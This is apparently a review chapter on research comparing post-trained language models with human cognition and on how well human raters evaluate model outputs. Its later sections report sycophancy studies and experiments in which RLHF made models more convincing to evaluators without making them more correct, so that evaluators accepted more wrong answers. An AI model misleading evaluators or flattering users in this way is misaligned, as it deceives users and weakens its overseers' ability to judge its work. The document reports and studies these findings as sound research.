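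### Limiting a model to rules that people could use

Researchers can build a model from rules that a person could plausibly follow, instead of asking it to explain itself in words. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* takes this approach. Its models process each fact separately with a learned rule, then combine the results with a fixed formula, such as Bradley-Terry.

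Suppose someone choosing between kidney patients gives half a point for each year of life gained, one point for having any dependants and one point for waiting at least five years:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 years: 5 points | 8 years: 4 points |
| Dependants | None: 0 points | Two: 1 point |
| Waiting time | Four years: 0 points | Six years: 1 point |
| Total | 5 points | 6 points |

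Patient B leads by one point, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance that the person chooses B. If B had four dependants instead of two, the prediction wouldn't change, whereas a linear model would raise B's score. A large neural network could learn to keep the prediction the same, but the rule would be hard to read from the network.

Restricting the rules a model can use needn't make its predictions worse. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* reports that its models predicted people's kidney-allocation decisions at least as well as earlier models of such choices. The paper also uses simulated decision-makers, which are useful because researchers know exactly which rule each one follows, which is never certain with a real person.

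The restriction means that the model can't represent some people's rules. The points in the table, like a linear model, couldn't represent someone who counts dependants only when the patient is young. A model can also fit someone's choices with the wrong rule, as the example of the doctor's two rules showed. But a person can read a short list of rules and object to one of them. Keswani and colleagues point out that an interpretable model lets people see how it decides, but that its reasoning may still seem foreign to them.

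### Learning which things people find similar

People's judgements can also change how a model represents the things it reasons about. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025, did this for models that process images. These models represent each image as a list of numbers, and similar things should have similar lists. But the lists often don't reflect the broad categories that people use. For example, a model might place a lizard closer to a leaf of the same colour than to a dog, although people would group the two animals together.

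In one experiment, researchers first trained a model to imitate people's judgements of which images are alike. They then used it as a teacher to adjust the representations of other vision models. The adjusted models matched people's judgements more closely, both on fine distinctions and on broad categories. The adjustment also improved their performance on a range of standard computer vision tasks.

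This is evidence that human judgements can change a model's concepts as well as its final answers. But a similarity judgement contains no reasoning steps, so two doctors could agree completely on which patients are alike and still use different rules to decide which patient gets a kidney.

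## Psychological tests of models before and after post-training

The models in the previous section learned from records of how people decide. Ordinary post-training has other aims, such as teaching models to follow instructions or solve problems correctly, and it could make their answers either more or less like people's. Researchers measure this effect by giving the same psychological tests to a base model and its post-trained version.

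### Predicting 26 million responses

The largest comparison of this kind is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, which Binz and colleagues published in May 2026. They assembled Psych-201, the successor to the dataset behind Centaur, with 25,906,599 responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions and everything else they saw.

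In one experiment, participants pressed E if a word existed in English and R if it didn't. One participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk", but also pressed R for "seaplane". To predict this person's responses well, a model has to allow for such mistakes.

The researchers scored predictions as they had for Centaur, by the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the person's actual response (the negative log-likelihood). Suppose someone judges ten words and gets seven right. Model A always gives the correct key a probability of 90%, and Model B always gives it 70%:

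| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score when the person is right | −ln(0.9) = 0.11 | −ln(0.7) = 0.36 |
| Score when the person is wrong | −ln(0.1) = 2.30 | −ln(0.3) = 1.20 |
| Average over ten words | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Model B's lower score means that it predicts this person better, although both models assign a higher probability to the same key every time. Model A scores worse because it overestimates the probability that the person will be right.

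Binz and colleagues compared a base model with its post-trained version using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the individual scores. For example, if the averages are 0.61 and 0.66 and the standard deviation is 0.5, d is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10. They calculated d for each experiment and then averaged the values.

Post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted people less well than their base models in almost every direct comparison. The average drop was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, 0.14 for reasoning models, and 0.07 for vision models, which can also process images.

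These effects are small by the usual convention, under which even a d of 0.2 is small. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen score from a reasoning model would be worse than one from its base model about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But scores vary widely between responses, which keeps d low even when a shift is consistent. This shift appeared across model families and sizes.

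The gap widened with each generation of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so newer post-trained models don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones. Binz and colleagues report this trend only for Qwen.

### What could explain the drop

Greater certainty, like Model A's, may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. If post-trained models were only more certain of their answers, their most likely answer would usually still be the base model's, so they should guess people's choices correctly just as often. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and the post-trained models guessed correctly less often.

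The format of the test could also matter, because predicting the next response in a transcript is close to what a base model learns to do, while post-trained models learn to reply to a user. The researchers tried presenting the transcripts in each model's own chat format, but this made the post-trained models' predictions worse, so the main results use the plain format.

The drop was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language, and that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts and biases with correct answers. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them. Binz and colleagues also describe RLHF as designed to maximise user engagement, which doesn't fit InstructGPT, whose training rewarded answers that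 contractors were likely to prefer.

Binz and colleagues compared the finished models with their base models, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. Any stage of post-training could have caused the drop. Reasoning models had the largest average drop, and much of their training uses automatic checks rather than human ratings. Vision models also got worse, although learning to process images has little to do with pleasing raters. Some of them may have had other post-training too. Centaur shows that further training can also improve predictions when its goal is to match people's responses.

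Researchers often try to make a model more human-like by describing the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving details such as the participant's age, nationality and education. This barely changed the predictions (d between −0.02 and 0.02), even in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour. The transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which may make the interview redundant.

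### Biases that became stronger

Binz and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart's *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), as evidence that human-like biases tend to give way to more rational behaviour in models with more post-training. But Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found the opposite for three well-known biases:

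- Decoy effect: people become more likely to choose an option when a clearly worse version of it is also on offer.
- Certainty effect: people favour a sure gain over a risky one that pays more on average.
- Belief bias: people judge whether an argument is logically valid partly by whether they believe its conclusion.

The test for the certainty effect has two versions. In the first, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the second, both chances are four times as high, so it chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 gamble pays more on average in both versions, but many people switch to the $3,000 once it is certain.

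The bias score is the difference between how often a model picks the $3,000 option in the two versions. If it picks that option 90% of the time when the money is certain and 70% of the time when it isn't, the score is 0.20. A score of 0 means no bias, and a negative score means a bias opposite to people's. For belief bias, the researchers compared arguments about real things, such as diamonds, with arguments about invented ones, such as "zint".

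| Model | Tuning | Certainty | Belief (valid arguments) | Belief (invalid arguments) | Decoy (cheaper option) | Decoy (dearer option) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
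| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mistral | None | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

The tuned models in every family scored higher for the certainty effect and belief bias. The results for the decoy effect were mixed, partly because some models had fixed response patterns. The original DaVinci nearly always chose the last option in the list. Flan-T5 nearly always preferred the more expensive product even without a decoy, so a decoy couldn't make it choose that product more often.

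DaVinci-003 scored higher than DaVinci-002, and Itzhak and colleagues take this as a sign that RLHF can strengthen biases further. But OpenAI hadn't published details of how it trained these models, and the researchers acknowledge that other differences between them could explain the higher scores.

A base model can score low on belief bias without reasoning well. A model that answers logic questions at random would score 0, because it would do no worse on believable conclusions than on others. Among the GPT models, belief bias rose along with accuracy on the logic questions. A model may need to be able to do a task before it shows a human-like bias in it.

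The way the researchers asked the questions also affected the scores. They read the tuned models' choices from the text the models wrote, but inferred the base models' choices from the probabilities of the possible answers. When they showed the Mistral base model examples of the format before asking the questions, using unrelated choices such as a white or a black shirt, its score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. This base model already had the tendency, and tuning may only have made it easier to see. The other base models' scores stayed low with examples.

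### Whether biases come from pretraining

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested directly whether such biases come from pretraining, the initial training on text, or from tuning. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with answers, and repeated each combination from three random starting points. If the instructions cause the biases, models tuned on the same set should have similar biases. If pretraining causes them, models built from the same base should be similar.

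The tests covered 32 biases, including anchoring. In one version of the anchoring test, the model had to decide how much to allocate for some purpose. In the other, it first read "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" Anchoring would make its answer higher in the second version.

The models' biases depended more on the base model than on the instructions. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when groups are clearly separate and close to 0 when they overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instructions scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

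A score of 0.104 still means the groups overlap a great deal. OLMo and T5 differ in size, design and training text, so the common pattern could come from any of these. Random starting points also affected the results. Across the 32 biases, the average scores of the researchers' own tuned models correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

Tuning can change a model's biases by a large amount, although Itzhak and colleagues conclude that it makes only minor adjustments to biases from pretraining. In their results, the original tuning raised T5's belief bias on valid arguments from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. The base model may largely determine the direction of a bias, and tuning may determine its strength.

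This would also explain why, in the 2023 experiment, tuning brought out biases that the base models hardly showed. But the 2025 experiment tuned models only to imitate written answers, so it doesn't show how learning from people's preferences affects a bias.

### How tuning can strengthen biases and worsen predictions

The results of *Instructed to Bias* and the Psych-201 study seem to conflict because the two studies measure different things. The bias scores in *Instructed to Bias* show whether a model is biased in the same direction as people on a particular test, while Psych-201 measures how well a model predicts each person's response across many tasks. A model with a stronger bias than people have can do better on the bias scores and worse at predicting individual responses.

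Suppose 60% of people choose the certain $3,000. A base model that gives each option a 50% chance shows no preference, and its average score is 0.69, where lower is better. A tuned model that gives the certain $3,000 a 95% chance favors the same option as most people, but its average score is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 3.00, or about 1.23. It predicts people worse because it gives only a 5% chance to the option that 40% of them choose.

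Overconfidence can't explain the whole Psych-201 result, since post-trained models also guessed people's choices less accurately. Their accuracy could fall on problems like the disease question if a base model makes the common mistake and a reasoning model gives the right answer.

The models also come from different periods. *Instructed to Bias* mainly tested models from 2023 or earlier, before reasoning models became common. Even among these models, more training can evidently weaken one human-like bias and leave another stronger. Given one example of the format, GPT-4 scored lower than the older DaVinci-003 for the certainty effect (0.20 against 0.43) and slightly lower for belief bias, but much higher on one decoy test (0.38 against 0.00).

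### Reading times

Reading times offer a way to compare models with people without asking either to solve a problem. People tend to spend longer on words they don't expect. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log2(p), where p is the probability a language model gives the word in its context. After "She spread butter on her", a model might give "toast" a probability of 1/4 and "passport" 1/4,096. Their surprisals would be 2 bits and 12 bits, so readers should spend longer on "passport".

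Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, used 26 models, seven of them tuned, to predict how long people spent on each word in two collections of English texts. One collection used eye tracking, and in the other, readers moved through the text at their own pace. The researchers first predicted reading times from word length and frequency, then measured how much adding surprisal improved the predictions. They also tried two measures of the uncertainty in a model's predictions before each word.

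They conclude that tuned models are often worse than base models at simulating human reading. But in direct comparisons with their own base models, tuned models did worse in 19 cases and better in 15. GPT-3.5 did worse every time, while Falcon usually improved with tuning. On surprisal alone, the tuned Llama 2 and Falcon models beat their base versions in eight of ten comparisons.

The stronger evidence against tuning depends on a pattern among base models, where those that predict text better predict reading times worse. Large models seem to predict rare words and unusual phrases better than people do, and the models that best predicted reading times were among the smallest tested. Tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text, so on this pattern it should have made them better at predicting reading times. But in 32 of 34 cases, tuned models predicted reading times less well than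 the pattern would suggest. These cases come from only seven models and two collections of texts, so they are weaker evidence than 34 independent tests would be.

Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that RLHF might do more harm than other tuning, because Falcon's developers used a different method, but they note that the models also differ in many other ways. One of the two GPT-3.5 models was tuned without RLHF and still got worse, which weakens the case against RLHF in particular.

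Developers can instead train a model on reading times. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*. Their models became better at predicting human reading but worse at predicting text and at other language tasks. Tuning also affects how models write. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, found that post-trained models continued human-written openings in a less human-like way than base models did.

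### Trace length and human thinking time

The tests so far compare answers and word probabilities. Reasoning traces can be used to compare effort, because a model that writes more before answering has done more computation. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces with people's response times on seven kinds of reasoning task. Problems that took people longer also tended to get longer traces. The average correlation within a task was 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

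Trace length and people's response times had a correlation of 0.97 between tasks and 0.57 within tasks. The within-task correlation is better evidence, because the between-task one compares only seven averages, from tasks that differ greatly in how much work they need. Even so, trace length accounts for only about a third of the variation in response times within tasks (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

Hu and Wang ran a similar test on two of OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They used six of the tasks, including arithmetic, logic and judgements about causes. Correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. Changing the models' reasoning effort setting between low, medium and high made hardly any difference to the correlations.

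Hu and Wang infer that training had already fixed how the models divide their effort between problems. But the setting changed the length of the traces only a little, and hardly at all in arithmetic. Before presenting their results, they point out that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting didn't change trace length. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, so it remains unclear what would happen if the models thought for longer.

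Their arithmetic results are more informative. When the numbers were in digits, people took longer over sums that require carrying a 1, such as 47 + 38, than over sums that don't, such as 42 + 36. There was no clear difference when the numbers were in words. The length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces followed much the same pattern. This is hard to explain if the model just writes a lot about everything, which is roughly what Vankov and colleagues had suggested after finding long traces for problems as simple as 2 + 2.

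*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports a similar match for problems that require finding the most plausible explanation of some facts. The logical form of these problems doesn't show how difficult they are, so a model has fewer superficial cues to how much it should write. Models and people also tended to make similar errors.

None of this similarity has to come from human feedback, since the reasoning models in these studies learned largely from automatic checks. In an earlier study that Hu and Wang describe, smaller models that had learned by imitating a reasoning model's traces still wrote at length, but the length was less closely related to how hard people found a problem. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Reasoning training may therefore bring a model closer to people in how much effort it puts into each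 problem, even though the reasoning models in the Psych-201 study were worse at predicting people's answers.

Similar effort also doesn't show that people and models solve problems in the same way. If the disease question involved two tests instead of one, someone counting cases among 1,000 people would need more steps, and so would someone using Bayes' theorem. Both would take longer because the problem is harder, even though their methods differ. Dujmović compared a bird and a car to make the same objection, that two things can behave alike but work quite differently.

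De Varda and colleagues replied that they were comparing what a problem requires of anyone who solves it well, and weren't claiming that models and people use the same procedure. The evidence supports this narrower claim better. Hu has also argued that a reasoning trace may help a model reach an answer without faithfully describing the model's computation, and the length of a trace can't show whether the description is faithful.

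### Human-like moves in reasoning traces

Reasoning traces often contain phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which look like signs of a person thinking. To see what such passages do, Chen and colleagues sorted 277,534 steps from mathematical traces into 17 categories, including organising earlier results, guessing at a hypothesis, checking for errors, explaining an error and switching to another approach.

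In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 calculates that a triangle has an area of 81, although the problem states that part of it has an area of 288. It works out that the coordinates it used were only for drawing the diagram, and then starts again. A good student might also notice the contradiction, find its cause and change the plan.

Such sequences were rare. The models mostly checked their work without identifying why something had gone wrong, and checking a wrong first answer rarely corrected it. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, and all five corrections were to the answer's format. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The words "let me check" therefore don't show that a model is checking as a person would when ready to change the answer.

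Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer. They stopped each trace after that answer and told the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases, so the models could evidently correct some errors that their usual checks missed. But the researchers gave these instructions only when they knew the answer was wrong, so the result doesn't show how often the same instructions would lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

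They also tested whether individual steps mattered to the result by replacing steps with incompatible ones on ten problems and letting the model continue from there. Many of the replacements did little damage, so the steps they replaced can't have been essential. A reader would therefore be mistaken to treat every step as part of the reason for the answer, though people also write down things they don't need.

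Chen and colleagues use human thinking only as a template for describing the traces and don't claim that the models work the same way internally. Their main analysis compares right and wrong solutions by models and includes no human solvers. Researchers could sort transcripts of people thinking aloud, such as the recordings from the Game of 24, into the same categories and compare how often each occurs and what follows it. Even a close match would be hard to interpret, because models learn from text in which people explain their reasoning. In one trace from the study, the model settles on a wrong answer with the words "Given the time I've spent". A person who writes that is probably tired or short of time, but a model could produce the same phrase only because people often write it before they give up.

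## Experiments on human raters, and how developers treat the reasoning trace

A model that writes "let me check" without correcting anything can look careful to a human rater. Raters often have only a few minutes for each output, and their approval becomes part of the training signal. If they approve an output because of its confident tone or because they like its conclusion, training will reward those qualities as well as sound reasoning.

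### Confident tone and missed errors

An overall rating doesn't show which qualities a rater noticed, so *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compares overall ratings with checks for specific errors. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Language models wrote most of the texts, which included news summaries and how-to guides.

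The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstating information from the request lowered it much less. Raters agreed most about refusals, which are easy to spot (0.94, on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa), and least about factual errors, which take work to check (0.64).

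Some of the texts were attention checks that answered a different request. Raters rightly marked these down for relevance, but they also marked them down for factual accuracy, even though a text about the wrong product can still be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and then find errors to match it. If so, feedback that looks detailed, such as a separate mark for each type of error, may partly repeat one overall impression.

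In a second experiment, the researchers told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and showed crowdworkers only the answers. They also checked a sample themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

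The researchers estimated the true error rate themselves, and they acknowledge that their estimates aren't strictly unbiased. They are also cautious about whether training on human preferences makes models more assertive. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained by RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models in the study, but it is only one model and differs from the others in many ways besides RLHF.

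### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward sycophancy, where a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in HH-RLHF, a public set of preferences collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They fitted a formula much like Bradley-Terry, in which each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being preferred.

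The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

Sharma and colleagues then tested raters on 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why, and one that agreed with it convincingly. To make the test hard, the researchers generated 4,096 agreeing answers to each misconception and used the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They weren't the users who held the misconceptions,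 so when they chose the agreeing answer, it was because they couldn't tell which answer was true, not because it flattered them.

The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, had a similar problem. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The second comparison is uneven because the correction was a short note, while the agreeing answer was the best of thousands of attempts.

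Sycophancy has sources besides human preferences. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training must have contributed. When the researchers used the reward model to choose among up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured went down.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. They used HH-RLHF again, along with two other preference datasets. For each dataset, they calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable.

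| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Crowdworkers imagining that they had written the request | Visitors to a public website that compares models | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
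| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple theory that raters teach models to flatter. The results for valid factual claims fit this conclusion. But the largest difference they list for any kind of claim, 23.4 points, is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so that figure could be imprecise.

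The differences between the columns suggest that the preference depends on who judges and what the developer asks them to do. Someone voting on a public website may pick the answer they like, while an annotator in a study of values may think harder about whether the user deserves agreement. The three sets also contain different conversations, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the raters.

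Some sycophancy arises without any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with automated judges whose rubrics either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. They had picked values likely to have this effect; when values were picked at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised it more, by about 7 points on average across 14 finished models.

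### Approval without correctness

These studies show what raters favour, but not what happens when a model trains on it for a long time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct. They used two tasks with known answers:

- Reading: the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
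- Programming: the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience of the Python language had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run their own tests.

The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct decisions. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated the quick checks people had made in a pilot study but used no human ratings.

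| | Reading, general preferences | Reading, judgements of arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from a reader guessing between two answers.

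The evaluators made no less effort after RLHF. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). But reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary pace takes about 15 minutes, so in three minutes readers could only search for supporting passages. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether their outputs were actually correct, correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

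A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), casts doubt on how ordinary this training was. Chandna and colleagues inspected the code and found that it cut every passage in the reading task to about 480 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and roughly 86–88% did not, so the model usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it couldn't assess whether an answer was correct.

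Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three settings, the reading task with general preferences. With the original code, they reproduced the finding that reward rose while correctness fell slightly. They then supplied the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%.

They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but the newer model or the added reasoning must have made some difference too. When they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, correctness stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't read long documents either. The original paper doesn't mention this, and the evaluators in its experiment did have the passage.

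Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so its error rates still stand as a measure of how people judged the outputs they saw. How often normal RLHF produces such outputs is in doubt. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody in this exchange reran the experiment with that fixed. The corrected reading experiment suggests that rewards learned from ordinary preferences can improve correctness, provided both models have the information they need.

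Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether an output was correct, and they suggest testing whether more detailed feedback would be more reliable. A rater who marked each claim in an argument might catch a false one, but a rater with three minutes would have to split that time among the claims.

### Whether readers can follow a trace

A rater can confirm that every step in a trace is true and still misunderstand how the steps depend on one another. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tests whether people can identify these dependencies. Participants see a question and a reasoning model's steps, with one step marked as the target and four earlier steps marked as candidates. Removing one of the four changes the target, and participants have to identify which one. They also see what the target would change to. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

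In the sound part of the disease solution, for example, the target might be "one positive result in 51 comes from an ill person". Most readers would expect this to depend on the step that counts about 50 healthy people with positive results, but if the model had already arrived at 2%, removing that step might change nothing. The only way to know is to remove the step and have the model continue.

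The paper's title gives its conclusion, that people perceive the wrong narrative. The researchers describe the test as a lower bound on the mismatch between the dependencies people see and the real ones. Someone reading an ordinary trace gets no hint and doesn't know that exactly one of four steps matters. The researchers also ask whether readers who agree with each other are right, because people can share a wrong story about a trace just as they can share a mistake about base rates.

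Removing a step from the reasoning is a useful test of whether the answer depends on that step, but it can miss some dependencies. If a fact appears twice, removing one instance may not change the answer, even though the answer depends on that fact.

The step labels described in earlier sections can be accurate even if readers misjudge which steps the answer depended on. A rater who marks a step correct is judging whether it follows from the text above it, and doesn't need to know how the model used it. The labels become misleading when a developer treats them as approval of how the model reached its answer.

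### Weighting and pooling raters' judgements

Some proposed remedies change how developers collect or combine judgements rather than changing the model. AISI suggests giving more weight to confident choices, or less weight to raters whose confidence poorly predicts whether they are right.

Suppose three raters judge the disease question. Two are each 60% sure that the answer is 95%, and the third is 90% sure that it is 2%. A simple majority picks 95%, which is wrong. One standard method weights each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's confidence. The two votes for 95% then have a combined weight of 0.81, and the vote for 2% has a weight of 2.20, so the method picks 2%. But if the first two raters are each 80% sure, their combined weight rises to 2.77 and the method picks 95%.

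Weighting raters' judgements by confidence helps only if people are less sure when they are wrong. In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted more wrong answers with full confidence after the model was trained with RLHF, although the bonus payments discouraged them from admitting uncertainty. Schroeder and colleagues found that AI suggestions made crowdworkers more confident without improving their understanding. Weighting people by their past accuracy avoids part of this problem but requires enough questions with known answers.

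*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of these ideas. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying and whether a planned action was unsafe. Three people judged each question and gave their confidence, and their most common answer became the committee's answer.

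Committees answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and the Sonnet model 65.3%, but they often made different mistakes. On 12.7% of the questions, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would get 78.0% right.

Confidence was a poor guide to whether to trust the person or the model. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the rules averaged 0.3 points below the result of always using the better source. Agreement within a committee was also a weak sign that the committee was right. A right answer would have stronger agreement than a wrong one about 64% of the time, where 50% is chance.

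The researchers also gave some raters help from AI models. One version showed three possible answers from Sonnet, each with reasons, in random order. In another, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, three answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All questions, smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
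| Questions Sonnet gets wrong, three answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Gemini gets wrong, smaller questions from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The overall figures hardly changed, but raters with help corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. They did better on the questions the model got right, where developers need them least. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups of raters and can't be sure the help caused the difference. In the training experiments with model-written critiques, raters with help found more flaws, so the effect probably depends on whether the model shows them an answer, which encourages them to agree, or a criticism, which gives them something specific to check.

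This study bears only indirectly on AISI's proposals. It used confidence mainly to choose between people and a model, whereas AISI proposes weighting raters against each other. It also didn't train a model on the pooled judgements, so it can't show whether better pooling leads to better reasoning.

AISI also proposes letting raters discuss a case before they decide. It cites earlier research in which discussion greatly affected groups' accuracy, but that research did not study judgements used to train an AI system. A fair test would have raters label cases with known answers before and after discussion, then compare their accuracy.

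In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, large increases in the time people took didn't consistently make them more accurate. According to AISI's agenda, the best strategy for raters is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard cases and spend more time on those in between, because extra thought adds nothing to an easy case and too little to a very hard one. Nobody knows whether people do this when they judge AI outputs.

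Shi and colleagues also suggest two ways to address the loss of independent judgement. Developers could ask raters for their own answer before showing them the model's. They could also give raters search results and evidence without the model's verdict. The paper cites an earlier study in which the second approach led people to rely on AI more appropriately.

### Solutions that are easier to check

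A developer can also train the model to write solutions that are easier for a person to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could verify. Training for both correctness and ease of checking produces fewer right answers than training for correctness alone.

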